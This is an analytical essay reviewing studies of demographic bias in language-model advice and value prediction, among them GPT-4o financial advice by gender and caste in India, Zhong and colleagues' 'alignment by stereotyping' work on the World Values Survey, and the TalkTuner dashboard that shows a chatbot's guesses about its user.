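The gap nearly disappears when the prompt names a district. Mahajan concludes that GPT-4o relies more on gender when it knows nothing about where a person lives. That is plausible, but the two sets also differ in age. Everyone in the district comparison was 25, while the gender-only set covered 13 ages from 18 to 70. (Mahajan's text describes the caste set as the one with a fixed age, but the number of prompts fits only if it was the district set.)

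Among 25-year-olds in the gender-only set, the median gap in starting resources was already zero. After the advice, the median gap was 5,000 rupees, compared with 10,000 in the district set. Naming a district may therefore have done little to reduce the gap. Comparing the averages for 25-year-olds in both sets would help settle this.

The district set is better for studying the advice itself because men and women started with almost the same resources. GPT-4o still projected that men would gain 52,100 rupees and women 47,200. The gap in average monthly income grew from 700 rupees to 3,200, or 19 per cent.

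The wording differed too. Terms such as "stock", "equity" and "crypto" appeared in 43 per cent of answers to men and 34 per cent of answers to women. Answers to women more often mentioned government schemes (49 against 37 per cent) and family members or dependants (9 against 2 per cent). These figures come from a keyword search, which can't distinguish advice to buy shares from a warning against them, so they show only that the topics differed.

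SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026) quotes a pair of answers in which GPT-4o told a man to put a small monthly sum into a balanced mutual fund, and told a woman to consider a recurring deposit or a post office savings scheme. Either could be sensible. But at hypothetical annual returns of 10 per cent for the fund and 6 per cent for the deposit, saving 1,000 rupees a month for 20 years would leave the man with about 759,000 rupees and the woman with about 462,000. The fund could also lose money.

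Mahajan also used a language model to check the paired answers for bias, and it found bias in about 96 per cent of the gender-only pairs. Human reviewers agreed with 97 per cent of the 200 judgements they checked. The 96 per cent figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI's researchers had found that GPT-4o labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype when it was told which group had received each answer. The paired answers had an average similarity of only 0.44, but GPT-4o answered each prompt once, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

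### Whether a realistic guess is an error

On average, Indian women own less than men, and members of the Scheduled Castes own less than people in the General category. If GPT-4o's guesses reflect these differences, they aren't obviously mistakes.

The guesses do follow some real patterns. They were higher for educated, employed and urban people, and state averages had a correlation of about 0.8 or more with GDP per person. District averages were more weakly correlated with digital payments and brightness at night, at about 0.1 to 0.6. But all these correlations are across places, so they don't show whether 60 per cent is the right gap between a man and a woman of the same age, education and employment. Because the people are invented, there are no true figures to check the guesses against.

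Born and colleagues' objection to advice based on group averages applies here even if the guess is accurate. A woman who asks for financial advice knows what she earns, so the chatbot could ask her or express its advice as a share of her income.

Overestimating someone's wealth is also dangerous, because a person with no savings who buys shares may have to sell them at a loss when the rent is due. That is a good reason for caution with anyone whose savings are unknown, men as much as women.

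The difference in projected gains is harder to defend than the difference in starting wealth. GPT-4o's lower projections for women may realistically reflect greater obstacles to finding work, or they may result from more cautious advice. Researchers could separate these explanations by stating the same income and savings for everyone and comparing the recommended investments.

### Caste and government schemes

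Caste most clearly affected the content of the advice in how often it mentioned government schemes. GPT-4o mentioned them in 34 per cent of answers to users in the General category, 56 per cent for OBC, 71 per cent for SC and 74 per cent for ST. Answers to SC and ST users mentioned insurance somewhat less often than answers to General users.

Some of this could be useful adaptation, since India reserves some schemes for SC and ST applicants, and someone who states their category may want to hear about them. But Mahajan's search terms also include the Jan Dhan programme of basic bank accounts, which is open to everyone. If GPT-4o mentions such programmes mainly to SC and ST users, it is treating their category as a sign of poverty, and it may leave a poor person in the General category without information they need. The keyword counts combine both kinds of scheme, so they can't show which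 kind GPT-4o mentioned more often.

When the prompt gave no caste, GPT-4o mentioned schemes in 36 per cent of answers, almost the same as for users in the General category. Its estimates of total resources after the advice were also close to those for General users, although the margin of error was about 41,000 rupees either way. GPT-4o therefore seems to default to the General category, even though most Indians belong to the other three categories. There was no similar baseline for gender, because every profile was either male or female.

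People asking about savings may rarely state their caste. A surname could be a more common cue, but in the American comparisons, names usually had much weaker effects than stated identities. The gaps might therefore be smaller for users who gave only a surname. Testing this would require lists of surnames by caste and region, since people with the same surname can belong to different castes in different states.

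### Newer models

SmarterArticles describes two studies of financial advice that cover models other than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. In the first, the economists Richard Foltyn and Jonna Olsson tested 33 models and found that the share of savings the models recommended putting into equities differed between men and women by 1.8 percentage points on average. That is 1,800 rupees for someone investing 100,000. Because this measures the recommendation itself, a guess about the user's wealth can't inflate it as it does total resources.

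In the second study, Taha Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and request advice in their own words. They sent the requests mainly to GPT-5.2 and simulated the effects of following the answers for life. For most people, the advice would bring their behaviour closer to what economists consider sound. Comparing only men's and women's results can therefore miss that unequal advice may still leave both groups better off than no advice. Neither study covers caste, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o's successors make the same assumptions about it.

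### Career and pay advice for girls and boys

In October 2026, the children's rights organisation Plan International published a report on the advice ChatGPT gives to young people. *Selvitys* (2026), an article in the Finnish magazine Demokraatti, describes tests of ChatGPT 5.3, a survey of about a hundred young people on four continents and an analysis of data on how young people use AI. The researchers used private browsing so that earlier conversations wouldn't influence the answers.

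ChatGPT suggested careers such as nursing and childcare to users who said they were girls, and careers such as medicine and firefighting to boys. It also encouraged boys to ask for higher pay than it did girls. When users asked about managing their weight, it more often suggested walking and dancing to girls, and strength training and competitive sport to boys. Europa Press' *La IA aconseja música a las chicas y deporte a los chicos* (2026) reported what appears to be another result of the same research, in which ChatGPT suggested music to girls and sport to boys when they asked the same question.

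The pay advice is the hardest of these to justify, because a user's gender is no reason to ask for less money for the same work. The health advice is more complicated. ChatGPT sometimes warned girls about eating disorders but never warned boys. These disorders are more common among girls, so the warning may well help them, but boys who need it don't get it. Plan's researchers say this difference may reinforce the belief that eating disorders mainly affect girls.

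Demokraatti doesn't give the size of the pay gap or the number of questions, so the findings are better evidence that these differences occur than of how often they do. The survey is far too small to represent young people on four continents, but more than half of the respondents said that young people use AI for emotional support, which suggests why the advice matters.

The communications consultancy LLYC ran a broader test covering five models and 12 countries: Spain, Portugal, the United States and nine in Latin America. LLYC's *AI amplifies gender bias for young women* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of the answers described young women as fragile. That figure indicates unequal treatment only to the extent that it exceeds the figure for young men who ask the same questions. Some of the questions may have described a personal difficulty, which could lead a model to use such language for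 anyone.

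## A demographic profile against a conversation: predicting people's values across cultures

Mahajan invented the Indian users whose wealth GPT-4o guessed, so nobody could check the guesses. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, avoided this problem by having models predict real people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey on topics such as family, religion, trust and politics. They asked whether a demographic profile helps a model predict what one person believes, or only makes it treat that person as a typical member of a group.

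### Three versions of one questionnaire

The researchers took 1,000 respondents from the survey's seventh wave (2017 to 2022) and 55 questions, five on each of 11 subjects. Every question has ordered answers, such as a scale from 1 for "very important" to 4 for "not at all important". Seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.1, answered the questions in three conditions.

In the no-cue baseline, the model answered from its "general perspective". The researchers ran this 20 times and kept the most common answer to each question. In the profile condition, they gave the model details such as the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status, and it had to fit its answers to that person.

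In the dialogue condition, the model under test saw a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investment. GPT-5 played the user, based on the same demographic profile, and GPT-4.1 nano replied. One simulated user was a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia who asked which short course would raise his pay fastest, and the chatbot recommended advanced Excel. The model under test then had to answer all 55 questions as he would.

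The published profile gives a continent rather than a country, so a Nigerian and an Egyptian would have the same entry. It also leaves out religion, although *DVMap* (2026) found that religion can predict some values better than country does.

### Accuracy and distance from the group

Value alignment accuracy is the correlation between the model's 55 answers and the person's own, averaged over all users:

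$$\text{VAA}=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\rho(M_u,H_u).$$

Here $U$ is the set of users, $M_u$ is the model's list of answers for user $u$, $H_u$ is the user's own list, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the two lists rise and fall together perfectly. The score isn't the percentage of correct answers. A model can score well without knowing anything about a user, because most people agree on some questions, such as whether family is important. Some questions have 4-point scales and others 10-point scales, and the researchers don't mention putting the answers on a common scale. If they didn't, part of the correlation comes from the higher numbers on the longer scales.

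The second score depends on the group centroid, the typical set of answers of a demographic group. For each question, the researchers took the group's median answer. The homogenisation rate is the share of users for whom the model's answers lie closer to the centroid than the user's own answers do:

$$\text{HR}=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbf{1}\left(\lVert M_u-C_g\rVert<\lVert H_u-C_g\rVert\right).$$

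$C_g$ is the centroid of group $g$, the double bars denote straight-line distance, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers calculated a rate for each of six attributes and averaged the six rates.

Suppose there are three questions with answers from 1 to 5. The group centroid is (3, 3, 3) and one member of the group answers (5, 1, 4). Her distance from the centroid is $\sqrt{2^2+2^2+1^2}=3$. If the model predicts (4, 2, 3), the prediction's distance from the centroid is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2+0^2}=1.41$, so she counts as homogenised. But the prediction is only 1.73 from her own answers, much closer than the centroid is, and the rate does not reflect this. The table adds three other predictions for the same woman.

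| Model's prediction | Distance from centroid | Distance from her answers | Counts as homogenised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3) | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| (4, 2, 3) | 1.41 | 1.73 | Yes |
| (5, 1, 3) | 2.83 | 1 | Yes |
| (1, 5, 5) | 3.46 | 5.74 | No |

The third prediction counts against the model even though it gets two of her three answers exactly right. The last prediction doesn't count against it, although it is wrong on all three questions and off by the full length of the scale on two of them.

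Zhong and colleagues compare the models with a human baseline of about 50 per cent, which they get by replacing each person's answers with those of someone else in the same group. A rate of 50 per cent therefore doesn't show that a model has captured anything individual. A model that reproduced everyone's own answers perfectly would score zero. In the no-cue baseline, the model gives every user the same answers, which erases all individual differences, but the researchers put the rate there at about 50 per cent too.

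### What the profile changed

The table gives both scores. The two accuracy figures for dialogue are for career and investment conversations, and the homogenisation rates are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, no cue | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, dialogue | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0 | 19.5 |
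| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2 | 71.7 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8 | 32.4 |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate. The gains were largest for Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ, which had the lowest scores without a profile. Although the five models started far apart, they all scored between 0.605 and 0.617 with profiles. This may be about as well as they can do with so little information. GPT-5.1 gained only 0.029. For 80.8 per cent of users, its answers were closer to the group centroid than the user's own answers were. The researchers call this pattern "alignment by stereotyping".

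They used a permutation test to check whether the homogenisation had anything to do with users' groups. For age, for example, they shuffled the age labels among the 1,000 people, calculated the rate again, and repeated this 10,000 times. They express the gap between the real rate and the shuffled ones as

$$z=\frac{r_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{shuffled}}}{\sigma_{\text{shuffled}}},$$

where $r_{\text{real}}$ is the real rate, and $\mu_{\text{shuffled}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{shuffled}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled ones. For five models, including GPT-5.1, the real rate was significantly higher than the shuffled rates on all six attributes, with average z-scores from 4.67 to 8.09.

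These models' answers therefore follow demographic groups, but the test doesn't show that group membership accounts for most of the 80.8 per cent. Cautious answers near the middle of the whole sample are also fairly close to most groups' centroids, so a rate can stay high after shuffling. This is probably true of Qwen2.5 7B, which had a rate of 69.4 per cent but an average z-score of only 1.66, with significant results for just three attributes. Zhong and colleagues treat this model as critical evidence because its profile increased homogenisation while reducing accuracy. However, their evidence that groups were responsible is weakest for this model and one other.

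### When the average is the best guess

Zhong and colleagues borrow their idea of stereotyping from social psychology. *A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes* (Fiske and Neuberg, 1990) describes impressions of other people as ranging from category-based, which rely on a category such as "elderly" or "clerical worker", to individuating, which draw on the person's particular attributes. Most impressions fall between the two, depending partly on how much information people have and how motivated they are to use it.

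A profile of age, job and continent contains only categories, so a model given nothing else has little basis for distinguishing a user from others with the same profile. Suppose half the people with a certain profile answer 1 to a question and the other half answer 5. A model can't tell from the profile which half a user belongs to. To minimize its average squared error, it should predict 3, an answer nobody in the group gave.

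The same reasoning applies more generally. If $Y$ is a person's answer and $X$ is the profile, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid X])+E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)].$$

The best guess by squared error is $E[Y\mid X]$, the average answer of people with that profile. The variance of these guesses is the first term on the right. The variance of people's real answers also includes the second term, the disagreement among people who share a profile, so good guesses vary less than the answers they predict. A forecaster who knew every group's centroid and predicted it for each member would have a homogenisation rate of almost 100 per cent.

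*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) estimated how strong this effect is in the World Values Survey. Its descriptions of people were about 60 words long and covered religion, trust in others and attitude to tradition as well as age, gender and country. Even from these, the best possible guesses would keep only about 31 per cent of the standard deviation of people's answers. The profiles in Zhong and colleagues' test contain less information, so one would expect a high homogenisation rate from a sensible guesser.

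If a user has revealed only her age, job and continent, a model that guesses her values are near the average isn't ignoring anything she has said. The guess would be a stereotype if the model kept to it after she had given her own opinion.

### What the conversations could reveal

All seven models had a lower homogenisation rate after a conversation than with a profile, and GPT-5.1's fell to 32.4 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conclude that conversations contain evidence about the individual, such as the topics they raise and the positions they take, which can override a group stereotype.

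But GPT-5 wrote the user's messages from the demographic profile, not from the respondent's survey answers. The simulated Serbian's interest in Excel courses therefore adds no information about what the real man thinks of elections or religion, and a lower rate in this experiment can't mean that the model had more information about the real respondents.

The accuracy scores support the same conclusion. GPT-5.1 scored 0.539 after career conversations and 0.574 after investment ones, compared with 0.584 with no information. DeepSeek-V3 and the two smallest models also did worse after either kind of conversation than with no information. The comparison slightly favours the no-information baseline, which uses the most common of 20 answers and so removes some random error. Still, GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate and accuracy were both lowest after career conversations, when the homogenisation rate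 was 20.7 per cent, and noisier answers would explain both results.

One published example illustrates the noise. Llama 3.1 8B had to rate the Serbian clerk's confidence in elections from 1 ("a great deal") to 4 ("none at all"). Given his profile, it answered 3. After the career conversation, it answered 1 and wrote that he had a great deal of confidence. After the investment conversation, it also answered 1 but wrote that he had none at all. If most people in his group chose 3, both answers of 1 would move the model away from the centroid and make it look less stereotyped.

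The researchers' other measures also conflict with their conclusion. They averaged how much closer the model's answers were to the centroid than people's own answers were. By this measure, conversations moved five of the seven models' answers closer to the centroid than profiles had. The variety of answers within groups also fell for six of the seven. Neither result held for GPT-5.1. An average can disagree with a count of users if a few users' answers change a lot, but the researchers don't explain the disagreement.

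The instructions also differed between conditions. With a profile, the model had to personalise its response to the user's situation. After a conversation, it had to "adopt the user's perspective", and the final message began "Assume you are me". This request to play a role could explain some of the difference in results.

To see whether longer conversations helped, the researchers cut career conversations short for 200 users. GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate was 85.1 per cent after one turn, 80.5 per cent after three and 23.6 per cent after five. DeepSeek-V3's fell more gradually, from 61.6 to 36.6 per cent, while Qwen2.5 72B's stayed above 70 per cent. Simulated users gave most of their demographic details in their first message, so for GPT-5.1, putting those details into ordinary sentences made little difference by itself. The researchers suggest that the later drop came from accumulating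 personal detail. They report no accuracy for the shortened conversations, so the drop could equally have come from the model's answers becoming less reliable.

Prompt wording may matter in other settings. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five open models playing members of different groups. It found that presenting demographic details as an interview, or using names to suggest a group, can help reduce stereotyping.

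### Eighty real conversations

Zhong and colleagues also used 80 of the real conversations in PRISM. Three of the four models they tested gave answers farther from the group centroid after a conversation than with a profile. GPT-5.1's average distance rose from 1.78 to 1.98, about 11 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B's rose by 2 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

This is better evidence than the simulated conversations, because a real user's messages can reveal individual opinions. But the check measured only how far the model's answers were from the centroid. It didn't compare them with the participants' own values, so it can't show whether the answers got closer to those values or just further from the group's.

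In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) had six models answer 100 survey questions as simulated Americans, then measured how far each simulated respondent was from the nearest real one. Some models produced people who were too typical, while others produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. On an election survey, the most unusual respondents simulated by Qwen3.5 9B were far from the average because they were unrealistic. They were about 21 per cent farther from the nearest real person than equally unusual real people were from each other.

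Models can do better when they have substantial information about an individual. Ziaei cites a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who gave models transcripts of two-hour interviews with the people they were imitating. The models matched participants' survey answers 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Such an interview contains far more information about a person than a few questions about Excel courses.

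### Adding facts to the model's memory

In a small further experiment, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 facts about each user's values alongside the profile, as a chatbot's memory might. These facts, such as that the user strongly values family or is sceptical of government, came from the user's own survey answers. The homogenisation rate rose from 81.4 to 93.3 per cent. The researchers suggest that such facts can act as further signs of group membership, since people in the same group often share values.

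This is the only part of the main experiment that gave a model real information about the respondent beyond demographics. Unfortunately, the researchers report no accuracy for it. In the example with three questions, a model that moved from (1, 5, 5) to (5, 1, 3) would become far more accurate, yet the woman would now count as homogenised. The memories may have helped GPT-5.1 avoid wild guesses in the same way, but they may also have led it to rely more on the group, as the researchers fear. The researchers call the result preliminary, partly because they tested one model and always kept the profile in place.

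### Differences between groups that are too large

A lack of information can explain why a model gives group members similar answers, but not why its groups differ too much from each other. The best guesses would still have the right average for each group. To look for exaggeration, Zhong and colleagues calculated

$$\text{BA}=\frac{L_1(C^{\text{model}}_g,C^{\text{model}}_{g'})}{L_1(C^{\text{human}}_g,C^{\text{human}}_{g'})},$$

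where $g$ and $g'$ are two groups, each $C$ is a centroid, and $L_1$ adds up the differences between two centroids question by question. A ratio above 1 means that the model's groups are farther apart than the real ones.

With profiles, the average ratio was 1.77 for QwQ, 1.46 for Qwen2.5 72B, and about 1.40 for both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 7B. These four models considerably exaggerated the differences between groups, which is stronger evidence of stereotyping than a high homogenisation rate. Llama 3.1 70B (1.03) and GPT-5.1 (0.95) were close to accurate. GPT-5.1 had one of the highest homogenisation rates, but its answers look more like cautious guesses near the average than caricatures. After conversations, only QwQ and Qwen2.5 72B still exaggerated the differences.

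Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) also tested for exaggeration in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* and found that it varied by group. They asked 23 open models to rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, either with no profile or as a member of a particular group, and compared the ratings with those of real people. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found comments 0.052 more offensive than raters did on average. Telling chat-trained models to answer as a Black rater raised their offensiveness scores by 0.080, about 1.5 times the real difference.

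The models also produced differences that were not in the human ratings. Women's ratings of offensiveness were almost the same as the average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised their scores by 0.039. Asian raters found work emails slightly less polite than average, but the models rated them more polite when given an Asian profile. Across the three tasks, profiles brought the chat-trained models' ratings closer to those of white raters and men, but moved them farther from those of Black raters, Asian raters and women. Before chat training, profiles made the same models more accurate for all of these groups.

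Models exaggerate some differences but can understate others, such as those between countries' values. When asked about the values of different countries, the models in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) gave very similar answers, near the middle of nearly every scale. A user from a country with unusual values may therefore get answers that suit an average country instead of their own.

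### Countries where individuals disappear

Zhong and colleagues' averages don't show where in the world individual differences are lost most. Ziaei broke her results down by country, using 10,000 answers to six questions across 12 countries. She compared the standard deviation of the model's answers with that of people's own answers to calculate how much of the human spread the model kept.

Her most accurate model was an open 70-billion-parameter model she had trained further on other World Values Survey questions. The table shows how much of the spread this model kept in eight of the countries, and how much the best possible guesses from the same descriptions would keep.

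| Country | Best possible guesses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 35% | 87% |
| United States | 41% | 73% |
| China | 26% | 60% |
| Brazil | 20% | 55% |
| Indonesia | 26% | 28% |
| Kenya | 33% | 25% |
| Ethiopia | 38% | 16% |
| Nigeria | 31% | 11% |

In Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, the model's predicted answers for different people were more alike than their descriptions justified. A lack of information can't explain this, because the descriptions contained differences that the model failed to use. In the United Kingdom and the United States, its predictions varied about twice as much as the best guesses from the descriptions would. The descriptions can't support all of that variety, so it isn't necessarily a benefit to British or American users.

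The model predicted that all 1,544 respondents would say it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife. That was the most common answer worldwide, but people in Kenya averaged 3.44 on a scale where 1 means never and 10 means always. A developer might well want a chatbot to say that beating one's wife is wrong, but it is inaccurate to predict that everybody in Kenya agrees.

The gap between Western and non-Western countries seems to arise during later training. Before instruction training, Llama 3.1 70B produced equally varied answers for both groups. After supervised instruction training by another developer, the model kept 81 per cent of the spread in Western countries and 43 per cent elsewhere. But the earlier version's answers varied more than people's and had larger errors, so some of the lost variety was noise. The tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also kept less variety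 outside the West, while a small Qwen model showed little difference.

Even the most accurate model was right only 57.9 per cent of the time. Predicting each country's most common answer for everyone in it would have been right 63.2 per cent of the time, although that figure is somewhat inflated because Ziaei took the most common answers from the same data. The model lost much of the variety among individuals and was still less accurate than this crude rule. She asked everything in English, which may have disadvantaged respondents from some countries.

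### How much depends on the prompt

Earlier research gives reasons to be careful with all such experiments. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, added demographic profiles to tasks such as judging whether a comment was toxic. Depending on the model and the data, this changed up to 80 per cent of answers and improved accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. But the profile never changed every model's answer on the same text, and results varied greatly with the wording of the prompt.

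A change in the answers doesn't prove that the model used the demographic information. In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) gave four models cultural and non-cultural cues, with some questions where culture should matter and others where it shouldn't. All the models except GPT-4 changed their answers significantly in every case. The researchers compare this to a placebo effect, because almost any extra words could alter the answers. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) found that demographic details had more systematic effects than irrelevant ones, though some irrelevant details caused larger changes.

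The format of a survey question can matter as much as the culture. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for the full answer instead of its number, often changed the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. When told to answer as people from a particular country would, the models gave answers that were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as countries' answers were from each other. A prompt that the researchers had optimised on real answers reduced this to 1.9 times. They don't conclude that such surveys are useless, since models may respond more consistently in some circumstances.

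Zhong and colleagues checked several possible sources of error. Choosing different questions from the same subjects didn't change the models' ranking, and repeated runs of GPT-5.1 gave nearly identical accuracy. The permutation test makes a pure placebo effect unlikely for the five models that passed it, because random changes wouldn't follow users' groups. But these checks don't cover the order of the answers or the wording of the instructions, which also differed between the profile condition and the no-cue baseline. Those differences could account for some or all of GPT-5.1's small gain of 0.029. Giving the model another respondent's profile, with the same instructions, would show how much of the gain comes from having the correct profile.

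## Showing users what the chatbot assumes, and what tailoring does to trust

Zhong and colleagues had models predict people's survey answers, but those people never saw the predictions, so they couldn't correct them. Chatbot users usually can't see or correct what a chatbot assumes about them either. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to change this with TalkTuner, a prototype that displays a chatbot's guesses about a user beside the conversation and lets the user change them.

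How users react to seeing a chatbot's assumptions about them depends on whether they notice tailoring, want it, and trust the chatbot less once they learn of it. A person may enjoy advice without noticing that it is tailored, or notice and not mind.

### How TalkTuner works

TalkTuner runs on Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open-weight model from 2023, and covers age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The researchers found no suitable collection of real conversations by people whose attributes were known, so they trained linear probes for these attributes on 13,900 conversations that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote while playing users from each group. They left non-binary users out of the final version, partly because the invented conversations conflated gender identity with sexual orientation.

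Every attribute starts as "unknown". As the conversation goes on, the dashboard shows the most likely value for each attribute, with a confidence between 0 and 100 per cent. A user who disagrees can pin a value, for example by setting "male" to 100 per cent, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

Pinning steers the model with a second set of probes, which the researchers trained on activations from the end of the user's message, just before the model replies. They tested this with 30 questions per attribute. For each question, they gave GPT-4 two answers written under opposite settings, such as high and low education, and asked it to match each answer to its setting. GPT-4 was right on 93 to 100 per cent of the questions, depending on the attribute, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

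One test question was about getting from Los Angeles to Hawaii. The chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights, but when the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights. That claim is false, even if someone short of money might prefer a cheaper connecting flight.

### What nineteen people made of it

The user study had 19 participants, 11 women and 8 men. All had degrees, 16 were students or researchers, and only two were over 35. Each asked for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chatbot for one task, a dashboard without controls for another, and the full dashboard for the third.

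After six messages, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. Across whole conversations, it was right 70.4 per cent of the time for men and 58.6 per cent for women, though with so few participants this difference could be due to chance. When one woman mentioned that she didn't own any dresses, the dashboard classified her as a man with only some schooling.

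The dashboard could be informative even when the chatbot guessed wrong. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot was treating him as a woman. He would have welcomed a conventional answer for men, so he wanted a correct guess rather than no guess.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their desire to see the chatbot's guesses in future at 6.11 on average, and their desire to use the controls at 6.00. They were also significantly more willing to use the dashboard again than the ordinary chatbot. But Chen and colleagues describe randomising only the order of the tasks, not the order of the interfaces, so novelty or practice may explain part of that preference.

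Participants valued the controls most when the chatbot had guessed wrong. Five preferred clicking a control to writing a better prompt because it was simpler. But five participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences, and seven worried about privacy. One pointed out that a poor person might dislike having to mark their own status as low.

### How trust changed

Ten participants said their trust in the chatbot depended on whether the dashboard described them correctly. Accurate descriptions tended to increase their trust, and being able to correct a mistake also helped.

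Experimenting with the controls often had the opposite effect, because nearly half the participants found answers they considered biased. One man had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he set his status towards low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. A woman who got better advice after changing her gender to male was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". Three other participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

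These discoveries are weaker evidence of bias than they may have seemed to the participants. Each comes from comparing two answers, which can differ by chance. Pinning also pushes the model hard towards one group, perhaps harder than a normal conversation would. The woman learned how the chatbot answers when its internal state is set to "male", which may not be how it answers a man who makes the same request.

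Lower trust can be justified, because readers have good reason to trust information less if it depends on a wrong guess about them. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 about chatbots' information on health, law, elections, climate change and public services. On each of these subjects, between 63 and 70 per cent trusted its accuracy at least somewhat. Ideally, a dashboard would lower trust only in the answers affected by a wrong guess. The TalkTuner study didn't test for this, because it didn't measure whether participants got better at telling good advice from bad.

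### Controls in current assistants and later prototypes

The controls in current assistants mostly cover stored information. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) reproduced two of ChatGPT's settings for an experiment, one that turns memory on or off and one that controls whether OpenAI may train models on the user's chats. Claude's users can choose whether it stores sensitive topics, and Gemini's users can ask for a reply without personalisation. None of these settings shows what a model infers from the wording of the current chat. ChatGPT's estimated age category comes closest to TalkTuner, since users can see it and dispute it.

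Users can read a stored note word for word, but TalkTuner's percentages come from probes, and tests by Garg and by Holmov and colleagues give reasons to doubt those. A company would need to test such a dashboard on real users before putting it in a product. Otherwise, it might show users confident guesses that had little to do with the answers they received.

Some later prototypes display other things. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) uses steering to match answers to preferences such as cost and cuisine, which the user sets with a slider or the system learns from the conversation. A user looking for a cheap restaurant can set the price without telling the chatbot that they are poor. *Neural Transparency* (2025) shows people who are designing a chatbot a prediction of its personality before they talk to it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) is closer to TalkTuner's purpose. It showed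 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences drawn from their chat histories and asked what control they wanted over those inferences.

Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that users should know when a model infers their identity and should control whether, when and how the inference affects its answers. This is a claim about what companies owe users, so it doesn't depend on how many people would open a dashboard.

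EU data protection law already restricts some of these guesses. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations from processing data that reveal a person's ethnic origin or religious beliefs, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this covers data that reveal such facts indirectly, such as a partner's name that reveals someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the ban applies even if the revealed information is wrong. A stored note that a user is probably Muslim, based on questions about fasting, would therefore very likely fall under Article 9 even if the user is Christian. The law is less clear about a guess that exists only in a model's activations during one chat, since nobody records or reads it. A dashboard would turn that guess into an explicit statement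 about the user, so a company might need explicit consent before displaying a user's presumed religion.

### Whether users notice

Eight of the 19 TalkTuner participants were surprised that the chatbot made assumptions about them or that the assumptions were so accurate. A larger study, *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people can tell what a model could infer from a text. The researchers showed 240 American adults short invented online comments, each of which revealed one of eight attributes, such as age, income or place of birth. Participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each attribute.

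Participants recognised the revealed attribute 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for random guessing. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60 per cent, and worst on occupation, at 21 per cent. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

The participants knew they were looking for clues. People would probably notice even less in an ordinary chat, when they are trying to get a recipe or a cover letter. The study also tested only whether people can foresee an inference. It is harder to notice that an inference has changed an answer, because users never see the answer someone else would have got.

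Even after learning which attribute a comment revealed, participants who rewrote the comment to hide that attribute from a model succeeded only 28 per cent of the time. ChatGPT succeeded 50 per cent of the time at the same task. One comment began "MBA felt right", which revealed the writer's education. One participant changed "MBA" to "getting my degree", which hid the type of degree, while another deleted "career-wise" but left "MBA" in place. Rewording was the most common strategy and the least successful, because it often left the clue intact. Making a detail vaguer worked better.

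### Whether users want it

In the same study, 44 per cent of participants were at least slightly concerned about such inferences for all four attributes the researchers asked about, and 28 per cent weren't concerned about them for any of the four.

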